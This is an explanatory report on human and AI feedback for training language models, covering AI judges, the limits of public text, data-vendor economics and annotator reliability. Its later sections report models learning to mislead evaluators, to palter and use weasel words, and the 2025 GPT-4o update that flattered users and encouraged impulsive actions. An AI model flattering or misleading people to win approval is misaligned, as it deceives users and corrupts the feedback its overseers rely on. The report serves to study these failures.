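The team's tests of finished reward models depend less on its own labels, since some of the benchmarks have objectively correct answers. Having models alone filter the training comparisons raised the average score by only 0.1 points. In a separate experiment, people who saw just the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. They added 1.1 points with model-written guidance, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines and language models. Human judgement helped here mostly when people had good tools.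 Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models of 2025 on the whole dataset, so newer judges might do much better alone.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) uses human feedback to guide a judge model as it scores answers. Annotators compare two answers to a prompt and describe any sensitive information each one leaks and any necessary information it leaves out. When the assistant later writes new answers to that prompt, the judge reads the annotators' notes before comparing the answers. Typically only two people annotate a prompt, but their notes can influence the scores of many answers they never saw. This works only for prompts that someone has annotated, so the paper also trains a judge that learns from all the notes and can score answers without reading them.

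### Training without human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and removed human labels from the process. Their method has a pretrained model search for a set of labels that fit together. For example, it might have to mark as true or false the claims that lying is more harmless than honesty and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code. Marking both false fits a single idea of harmlessness, so the model can predict each label from the other. The search tries to maximise:

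score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others) − contradictions

The constant α balances the two parts. The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises one label at a time and fixes any contradictions. It always keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, which helps it recover from a bad start. The penalty for contradictions prevents the easy solution of marking everything true, which would also make the labels predictable.

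A model trained on these AI labels agreed with the majority of four people about which answer was more helpful and harmless 68.0% of the time, against 65.5% for a model trained on human labels. Each human training label came from one person, so the AI labels were better than individual annotators' labels for training a model to predict a group's choice.

In another task, the model had to work out which of two blog posts a man had written. The answers came from the bloggers' own profiles, so they didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The model got about 80% right, the same as with correct labels, while five human annotators averaged 60%. This is good evidence that human labels can limit a model's performance on tasks people are bad at.

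Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model that had learned from 5,000 comparisons without human labels. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher for chat and safety and lower for maths and code. But the scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, not from people. That model had probably learned from human preferences itself, and it may share some blind spots with the assistants it scored.

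The method fails when the developer wants something that the model has no reason to expect. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, since nothing in the task revealed the preference. Developers' wishes are usually less arbitrary, but some, such as rules about when to discuss a competitor's product, are similarly hard to guess. The team expects people to keep writing the principles and checking how models interpret them.

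### Judges that prefer their own answers

Language models tend to rate their own answers above those of other models, which researchers call self-preference bias. Lambert lists this and inconsistent judgement as known weaknesses of AI judges. In training, the bias can reinforce itself. If a judge gives higher scores to answers with tidy bullet points, and the assistant comes from the same family of models, the judge will reward a style the assistant already uses. Swapping the order of the answers won't help, because the judge will score the bullet points higher in either position.

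A common precaution is to use different models for writing and judging. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for assessing agents' whole sequences of actions, uses no model for both. A panel of judges scores each sequence, a second judging pass compares them directly, and only pairs on which the results agree stay in the data. Two people also check a sample.

Asking one AI judge the same question repeatedly does not always make its verdicts more reliable. Lee and colleagues had their largest judge write 16 explanations for each comparison and averaged the verdicts. Agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%, and it fell furthest when they made the explanations most random. Lambert mentions other research in which repeated sampling improved judgements, so the effect probably depends on the judge and on how the developer samples.

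Using a different company's model as a judge may not provide much independence. Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, measured how predictable replies to Reddit posts were to Qwen3-8B, an open model. GPT-4o-mini's replies were about as predictable to it as its own, while real people's replies were much less predictable and varied far more. If models from different developers write this similarly, they may also give similar judgments, though Wu and Khatua didn't test that.

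The Stanford project HumanLM aimed to build a user simulator, a model that responds the way real people would. When asked about a post on whether social media and politics are ruining your life, models either gave balanced answers or picked a side for much the same reasons each time. Real users also mocked the post's author or objected that many people aren't in a position to ignore politics.

Wu and Khatua trained one simulator on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same method. The reward, which measured how similar the simulator's reply was to the one in the data, rose steadily with synthetic replies but barely moved with real ones. The model may still have learned something from the real data, because no one could reliably predict which of many reasonable replies a stranger would write. But a developer who tested only on synthetic replies would have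 thought the simulator was improving, with no evidence that it was becoming more like real users.

### From demonstrations to evaluation

Synthetic data has replaced human demonstrations more than it has replaced other kinds of human feedback. Lambert writes that strong models now produce better example answers than most people can write at scale, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. People also couldn't write enough of them. OpenThoughts 3, an open dataset of worked reasoning, contains about 10 billion tokens, or very roughly 7.5 billion words, which would take 7.5 million hours to write at 1,000 words an hour. Small developers can train on examples from a stronger company's model, while a leading developer may train a large internal model partly to generate examples for the models it releases.

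The choice between human and AI feedback is less clear for comparisons. Lambert knows of no study that measures the best balance between human and AI labels across a broad range of tasks. Researchers also don't know whether human comparisons give developers finer control over traits such as an assistant's personality. Lambert advises beginners to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human feedback later.

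During training, models do most of the grading against rubrics, while people write the criteria and check samples of the grades. If people check only a few easy samples, they can miss the kind of generous grading that Mahmoud and colleagues found in weaker judges.

Evaluation also relies heavily on AI judges, but people still create many of the benchmarks and reference answers. If a model supplied the reference answers too, a high score could just mean that two models make the same mistakes. Keeping people in this role is fairly cheap. About 2,500 random comparisons are enough to measure a win rate to within two percentage points, which costs $25,000 at $10 each. Meta collected more than 500 times as many comparisons to train Llama 2.

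## How much human data can developers get?

Developers get human data from public text, paid work and the people who use their products. Public text is by far the largest supply, and researchers have tried to estimate its size and when models will have used all of it.

### The stock of public text

The best-known forecast comes from the research institute Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, according to the team's summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* In 2024 they revised their median date for using up public human text to 2028, with an 80% chance that it would happen between 2026 and 2032.

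The revised method starts from Google's index of the web, which the team put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Using ranges instead of single numbers gave a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that uncertainty comes from the size of the index.

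The team then adjusted its estimate by assuming that only 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on, and that training on the good text several times is like having three to five times as much of it. Keeping 20% and counting it four times, for example, gives about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's own summary, *Will we run out of data?*, gives about 300 trillion, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

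On the demand side, the largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. Four more years of that growth would take them to about 330 trillion. The team also made a projection from computing power. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and a given amount of computing goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. For C operations and D tokens, this means:

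C = 6 × (D / 20) × D, so D = √(20C / 6)

The team expected the largest training run of 2028 to use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which corresponds to training on 408 trillion tokens. But developers often train smaller models on more text than this calculation assumes, because small models are cheaper to run. If they used five times as many tokens per parameter, they would run out of text about a year earlier.

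The first forecast was too early partly because it assumed that about half of all good text had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful, can work better. The forecast also didn't allow for training on the same text more than once.

In *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI keeps the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and still expects that public human text could run out before 2030. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* reports that the AI Index Report 2026 also mentions the years 2026 to 2032. These later figures seem to repeat the 2024 estimate, so they add little independent support.

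Company disclosures are also too imprecise to settle the matter. At 2.4-fold growth, the largest training sets would have about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both ticked "more than 10 trillion" on the EU form, which is consistent with 58 trillion but also with 11 trillion.

*AI in 2030* argues that data as a whole won't run out by 2030, even if human text does. Images, audio and video might increase the public stock tenfold or more, although it is unclear how much text an hour of video is equivalent to. If data use keeps growing 2.7-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI now measures, ten times as much data would last only about 2.3 years longer. Reasoning training is a better way to deal with the shortage. DeepSeek's R1 model learned from an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers, and it generated trillions of tokens attempting to solve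 them. This method works where answers can be checked automatically, which excludes much of what people write about.

### Reading the same text again

Developers can get more out of the text they have by training on it repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises an influential result from 2023: about four passes over a text are nearly as good as fresh text, further passes help noticeably up to about 16, and passes beyond about 40 add nothing.

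Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models on repeated text and worked out how much fresh text would have given the same result:

value of a repeated token = (equivalent fresh tokens − unique tokens) / repeated tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model on the same 1 billion tokens four times, and it performs as well as a model trained once on 3.1 billion different tokens. The 3 billion repeated tokens helped as much as 2.1 billion new ones would have, so each repeated token was worth 0.7 of a new token on average.

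In the experiments, a token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens then fell, reaching one half after roughly this many passes:

2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

This gives between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and between ten and eleven at 300. Too much repetition can also do harm. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text ended up worse than the single pass. Going over one portion repeatedly before moving to the next was worse than spreading the repeats out.

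The best number of passes over a fixed collection of data fell as models got larger, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. Leading models are far larger, so the exact numbers may not apply to them.

Better training methods also get more out of the same text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models predict each next token twice, once from the normal text and once with random words hidden, which makes it harder to memorise passages. They estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, though it took more computing. Their models were small too, with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

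None of this multiplies the 300 trillion tokens by another four, because Epoch AI's figure already includes repeated passes.

### Less new text in public

The supply of human-written text grows much more slowly than training sets do. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the text on the indexed web increases by 0–10% a year. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites statistics from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and describes web data as growing roughly linearly while computing power for training grows exponentially. Models also generate some of the new pages, as a later section discusses.

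Many site owners now object to AI developers collecting their pages, through their terms of service or robots.txt, a file that lists what automated crawlers should leave alone. For *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains and found that in a single year, new restrictions covered at least 5% of all tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28%. Counting terms of service, site owners restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

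These figures measure what site owners ask for, and a crawler can ignore robots.txt. The restrictions have little effect on copies that developers already have. They mainly threaten the supply of recent text from good sources such as newspapers, but developers can buy licences for that text. Large companies can afford these licences more easily than universities or small developers can.

Public writing can also decline because people have less reason to do it. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs studied the programming forum Stack Overflow in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024). Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by 25% relative to similar forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. Stack Overflow might have been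 shrinking anyway, so these comparisons help isolate ChatGPT's effect. The average quality of posts didn't change significantly, and experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, so the decline wasn't limited to repetitive beginner questions.

Programmers still ask questions, but someone who once posted an error message on Stack Overflow may now paste it into ChatGPT. OpenAI can then see the question, the attempted fixes and sometimes whether the code ran. That record may be better training data than a forum thread, but only OpenAI has it, and other programmers can't check the answer.

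### What money buys

Developers could in principle pay people to write more text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. This estimate assumes that they type every day of the year without pausing. Paying people makes more sense for small amounts of valuable data, such as expert tasks and judgements.

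There are no good public statistics on this market. In *A Stargate for Data*, an essay calling for a data-collection megaproject, Will DePue puts spending on outside vendors at roughly $7 billion a year and predicts more than $100 billion by 2030. DePue doesn't explain where the first number comes from, and the second would require spending to nearly double every year for four years. Figures for individual companies make both at least conceivable. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that Scale AI had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, before Meta absorbed most of the company. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on practice environments alone.

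Mercor is the best-documented case in 2026, thanks to the financial document that 茄子 summarises. By June, monthly revenue had reached about $167 million, an annual rate of $2 billion, and Mercor expected that rate to reach $2.8 billion by December. Revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, an average of about $102 million a month, so the June rate is a better guide to Mercor's growth than to its revenue so far.

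The summary's claim that Mercor's revenue grew 70% from the first half of 2025 looks wrong. It would put revenue for that half at about $361 million. Revenue for all of 2025 was less than $614 million, so it would have had to fall in the second half, even though investors valued the company at $10 billion that year. The 70% may be a comparison with the whole of 2025.

The figures for pay are more consistent. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. At a $2 billion annual rate, the two thirds that goes to contractors would be about $3.7 million a day, and the company was still growing. The reported $4 million averages only about $133 per contractor per day. That would pay for 20 minutes at the $400 an hour that recruiters advertise for some lawyers, so most contractors must work short days, earn much less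 per hour, or both.

In November, Mercor announced raising $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. The total includes an employee tender, in which staff sell some of their shares, so not all of the money goes to the company. Foody's announcement gives no revenue figure to compare with the leaked ones.

Mercor's dependence on a few customers is a risk. Meta, which left after the data breach, hadn't returned by July. Mercor expects foundation-model companies' share of its revenue to fall from about 91% to less than a third by 2030, with most of the rest coming from start-ups and large businesses. It also plans an office in Asia, partly to attract Chinese developers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

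### Why more people aren't enough

Foody also writes that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network. If 30,000 of them are working on a given day, that is about 0.6% of the network, so the company isn't short of people who have signed up.

The total amount of work needn't be huge, either. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. Writing 100 practice tasks for each, at five hours a task, would take 400,000 hours, or about 13 hours from each of the 30,000 contractors. But the work can't be divided evenly among them, because each occupation needs 500 hours from people who know it, and extra accountants can't make up for a shortage of air traffic controllers.

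A sample budget shows how different the two kinds of work are. It assumes three minutes for a simple comparison, five hours for an expert task and expert pay of $100 to $400 an hour, with the vendor keeping a third of what the developer pays:

| | Simple comparisons | Expert tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Total work | 5,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| Price | $1–$10 each | $750–$3,000 each |
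| Total cost | $100,000–$1 million | $7.5–$30 million |

Time may be a bigger problem than cost. A thousand crowd workers working ten hours a week would finish the comparisons in half a week. If only 200 people are qualified for the expert tasks and each can spare ten hours a week from their main job, those tasks would take 25 weeks. By then the model may have improved so much that the tasks are too easy. Having a second expert check each task for an hour would add five weeks.

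Coordination also takes much of the effort. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, vendors have limited capacity to organise people, which is why developers have to book experts so far ahead. Vendors tend to favour customers with large budgets or famous names, so a new company may wait longer for the same experts. Lambert adds that some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

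Developers can, however, reuse expert work. If a model attempts each of the 10,000 tasks 1,000 times, the developer gets 10 million scored attempts, and the experts' contribution costs between $0.75 and $3 per attempt, in the same range as a single simple comparison. Rubrics spread the cost in the same way. But once the model succeeds at a task every time, it learns nothing from further attempts. The developer then needs a harder task, which probably takes longer to write and requires a scarcer expert. DePue thinks developers are already running short of hard tasks.

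Developers can also get more information from simple comparisons by asking people only about pairs where the reward model is unsure which answer is better. A 75%-accurate annotator adds the full 0.19 bits per comparison only when both answers are equally likely to be better. If the reward model is already 95% sure, and its confidence is justified, the annotator's choice adds only about 0.04 bits. Choosing uncertain pairs would then provide about five times as much information for the same money. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because some uncertain pairs contain two equally good answers. Developers also need some randomly chosen comparisons to catch cases where the reward model is confidently wrong.

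### A billion users

More than a billion people use AI, and their judgements cost developers almost nothing. If each of a billion users saw one request for feedback a month and 1% responded, developers would receive 10 million judgements a month, about seven times as many as Meta collected in total for Llama 2. Even a very low response rate would yield plenty of data, but developers can't use all of it, and the people who respond may differ from those who don't.

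Developers first need permission to use people's data. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's EU filing gives the share of users who let the company train on their data. Business customers are likely to be stricter. A reader commenting on DePue's essay predicts that most large companies with valuable data will insist that AI developers retain none of it, and will change suppliers if they suspect a developer is keeping it. These companies want to protect their commercial advantage as much as their privacy. A bank that has spent decades learning to assess loans, for example, gains little by teaching a model that its competitors can also use.

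The comment suggests that models should instead learn on the job, inside each customer's systems, without sending anything back. This could make the model more useful to the bank, but it wouldn't give the developer more human data.

Private messages are an even larger supply, but developers mostly can't use them. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold on the order of a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens. They call training on these messages a grave violation of privacy, because the people who wrote them didn't expect it. Competing companies control the platforms, so no single developer could use all the text. Even if one could, it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half.

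Unrepresentative feedback can mislead a developer even when there is a lot of it. Suppose programmers make up 10% of a chatbot's users but give half of all the feedback, and 80% of programmers prefer short answers, compared with 30% of other users. The feedback will show 55% in favour of short answers, when the true figure is 35%. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same proportions would make the wrong figure look more certain. A developer who follows the majority of the feedback will make the chatbot worse for most users.

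The developer can correct for this by weighting each group's ratings to match its share of users, which brings the estimate back to 35%. This requires knowing who the programmers are, which may mean collecting more personal information. It also assumes the programmers who respond are like those who don't, so it won't help if people mostly press the thumbs-down when they are angry.

A more reliable check is to pay a small random sample of users to answer. Developers could then use the paid answers to correct the free ratings, much as they can use human labels to correct an AI judge. Even then, users may miss errors because they often ask about things they don't know. A patient can say whether an explanation of a drug was clear, but usually can't tell whether the dose was right.

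## How reliable are the judgements people give?

Most preference comparisons have no answer key, so developers usually assess how reliable the labels are by giving several people the same comparison and measuring how often they agree.

### What an agreement rate implies

The annotators who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, the company's researchers agreed with its crowd workers only about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so these rates are only about 23 and 13 percentage points above chance.

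They are still compatible with fairly accurate annotators. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and two annotators each identify it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

At 73% agreement, each annotator is right about 84% of the time. If researchers and crowd workers agree 63% of the time and are equally good, each is right about 75% of the time. If the researchers are instead right 90% of the time, the crowd workers are right only about 66% of the time.

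Experts doing harder work agree about as often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports, three experts per pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, which implies 83% accuracy under the same assumptions. They agreed most on law and science, and least on the arts and daily life.

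The paper calls 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model that learns from these labels, and describes its own model's 65.7% as most of the way there. The bound looks too low. If the experts' errors are independent, a judge that always picked the better report would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three experts about 92% of the time.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a much higher figure, a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The experts who compared research reports scored about 0.43 on an unweighted version. However, Wang and colleagues calculated the 0.89 after removing outlying scores and discarding comparisons with large disagreements, so it measures how consistent the published labels are and gives little information about how often the annotators agreed before that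 filtering.

An average also hides the difference between easy and hard cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examines a different task, classifying texts according to written rules. Subject-matter experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that several language models classified alike, but only 60% of the time on texts the models classified differently. Comparing models' classifications is therefore an inexpensive way to find hard cases. An expert may not be able to settle those cases, though, because a second expert would often disagree.

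All these accuracy estimates assume that one answer really is better. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people prefer short answers and 16% prefer long ones. Two random annotators will agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). That is the same rate as before, but more training or clearer instructions wouldn't make the labels more accurate, because there are no errors to correct.

### Whether a label records a preference

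Asking people the same question twice would help distinguish settled tastes from errors. Annotators with settled tastes would give the same answer both times, while annotators who are right 84% of the time, with independent errors, would contradict themselves on 27% of repeats.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions of this kind. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They argue that developers have spent years refining how to combine people's preferences without checking that the labels express preferences at all.

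The argument draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them when they have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. At other times, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

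Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100: PRISM, where they rated chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where they rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

In PRISM, 44 of these contradictions involved exactly the same prompt and answer. One annotator saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The paper classifies the first case as a non-attitude. It classifies the second as a constructed preference, because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Of the 44 cases, it counts 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

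The 57% comes from 44 cases, all of them repeats that differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't apply to human feedback as a whole. Contradictory scores for a greeting probably do little damage, but contradictions about harm are more worrying. One PluriHarms annotator gave a score of 100 to a request for ways to run a nuclear reactor while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a similar request to suppress its automatic shutdown. Across prompts that the paper describes as equivalent, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points, although there were only three such pairs.

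Annotators who contradicted themselves less than the median also rated prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13 points. Averaging the ratings wouldn't remove a systematic difference like this. Part of the difference may arise because someone who rates every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

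One objection is that developers can already handle wavering, because the Bradley–Terry model can represent an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but they worry that the same 75% could also come from the wording or the order of the answers, which a model shouldn't learn. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

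Having annotators repeat some comparisons would be a fairly cheap way to check their consistency. At $5 a comparison, repeating 2,000 of 100,000 would add $10,000 to a $500,000 budget. But repeats can't reveal that annotators understand a criterion differently. If one person reads "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, each may be perfectly consistent.

### Whose judgement it is meant to be

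Whether disagreement is a fault depends on what the developer wants from annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time for. Under the evidence model, they provide information, such as whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Under the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the public.

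InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Coyne classifies Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence. It mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and didn't select them for agreement. Only OpenAI was trying to get everyone to apply the same standard, so the gap between 73% and 63% agreement is a poor measure of which company had better annotators.

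High agreement between annotators is a sensible goal under the extension model or when they are judging facts, but it is misleading when the aim is to learn what a varied population wants. If a developer removes annotators for disagreeing with the majority and then presents the rest as representing the public, it leaves out members of the public who hold minority views.

Coyne points out that instructions rarely specify which role applies. Annotators told to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may reasonably wonder whether to use the company's standards, their community's or their own. OpenAI's guide for Project Lily calls for answers that are "appropriately warm", also without specifying whose standards to use. Coyne suspects that this confusion contributes to low agreement among annotators, and recommends splitting the task into separate questions, each with its own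 kind of annotator. For example, a doctor could judge whether an answer about a drug is correct, and a representative sample of patients could judge whether its tone is acceptable.

Narrower questions may also be easier to agree on. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a paper on emotional support from chatbots, experts' ratings had a kappa of 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 for how far it reframed the problem. Both are much higher than the 0.43 for overall preference between research reports. However, the tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and because few replies were rated by more than one expert, the 0.80 could plausibly be anything from 0.58 to 0.90.

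### Keeping or discounting disagreement

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *Position* (not Ghafouri and colleagues' paper with the same main title) that developers should preserve disagreement for its own sake, because it reflects the variety of human values. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements purely to error. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends the argument to experts, whose disagreements it also treats as part of what needs explaining.

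Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank recommend publishing every annotator's label instead of only the average, which NVIDIA has since done for HelpSteer2. A reward model could then learn, for example, that 60% of people prefer one answer, rather than that the answer is better. Because the assistant must still give a response when people disagree, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling but record the dissenting opinions.

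This view conflicts with Ghafouri and colleagues' less than it seems to. Some disagreements reflect different values and others reflect no opinion, and a developer can't tell which from a single label per person. Keeping the full range of scores for "Hi there!", for example, does not preserve differences in values.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and gives less weight to disputed comparisons. The method guesses which answer is better in each comparison, then estimates how reliably each annotator identifies the better answer. It uses the reliability estimates to revise its guesses, and repeats these steps until the numbers settle. During training, a comparison counts for more if reliable annotators agree on it. Among five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and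 a 3–2 split gets 0.51, whereas standard DPO weights the two equally.

The measured gains are mostly modest. With DPO on MultiPref, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Simply dropping the comparisons about which annotators felt least confident raised it to 45.2%, about half the gain. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

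The largest improvements came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that performed poorly with noisy labels. In one case the win rate on another benchmark rose from 12% to 26%, still below the 32% the model had scored before any of this training. Huang and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

Their method also assumes that each comparison has a true answer. It classified 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging, and left them out of training. This removes noise if the annotators were confused, but if they had different values, it removes the disagreement that Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank want to keep.

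The method that Cai and Li propose for filtering users' choices faces the same problem. It estimates a user's attentiveness, η, from how often they choose the stronger of two models:

chance of choosing the stronger model = ½ + η × (attentive users' rate − ½)

If attentive users choose the stronger model 70% of the time, a user who chooses it 60% of the time has an η of 0.5. Someone who always clicks at random has an η of 0, but a careful user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers half the time also has an η of 0, and the developer would discard both users' choices.

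### Biases that people share

Weighting annotators by how well they match each other does not protect against a mistake most of them make. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several known biases in preference data: people favour longer answers, certain formatting, and answers that flatter or agree with them. An answer's opening words also disproportionately influence which one they choose. Length and formatting biases are the easiest to detect and correct. Flattery is harder, partly because developers may not think to mention it in their instructions.

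Some of the preference for length is reasonable, since a longer summary often contains more of what the reader needs, but training can exaggerate it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, which learned to write longer answers of lower quality. It also cites evidence that people approve of flawed answers that sound assertive. An annotator who doesn't know the correct answer has little to go on besides tone, and people who sound confident often are knowledgeable.

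People seem less prone than AI judges to favouring an answer because of its position. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average score was −0.003, almost exactly midway between favouring the first answer and favouring the second.

But the strength of a preference may depend on who trains the annotators. Scale AI's annotators on that project often chose −2 or 2, while those from the translation company Translated more often gave scores close to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have taught its annotators to give more decisive scores, or that Translated's prompts were easier and drew more similar answers. A developer who gives strong preferences more weight in training, as Meta did for Llama 2, could be fitting its model to a vendor's scoring habits.

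Together, several of these biases can teach a model to write somewhat like a salesperson. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on feedback. After training, more than 80% of its answers received an evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

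### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of flattery in a widely used product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides praising users, ChatGPT began to validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

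This can happen without any change to the main signal. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, and the new thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher. The flattering answer's total score is now 0.1 higher, so reinforcement learning will push the model towards flattery.

Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. OpenAI gave these reactions more weight than its expert testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

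The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in a test that counts thumbs-up ratings.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

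OpenAI said in a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block the release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models early.

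OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from training the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings probably contributed, but how much is unclear. They were also accurate in a sense, because many users did like the answers, and a filter for careless clicking would have kept their votes.

### Answers that judges can't check

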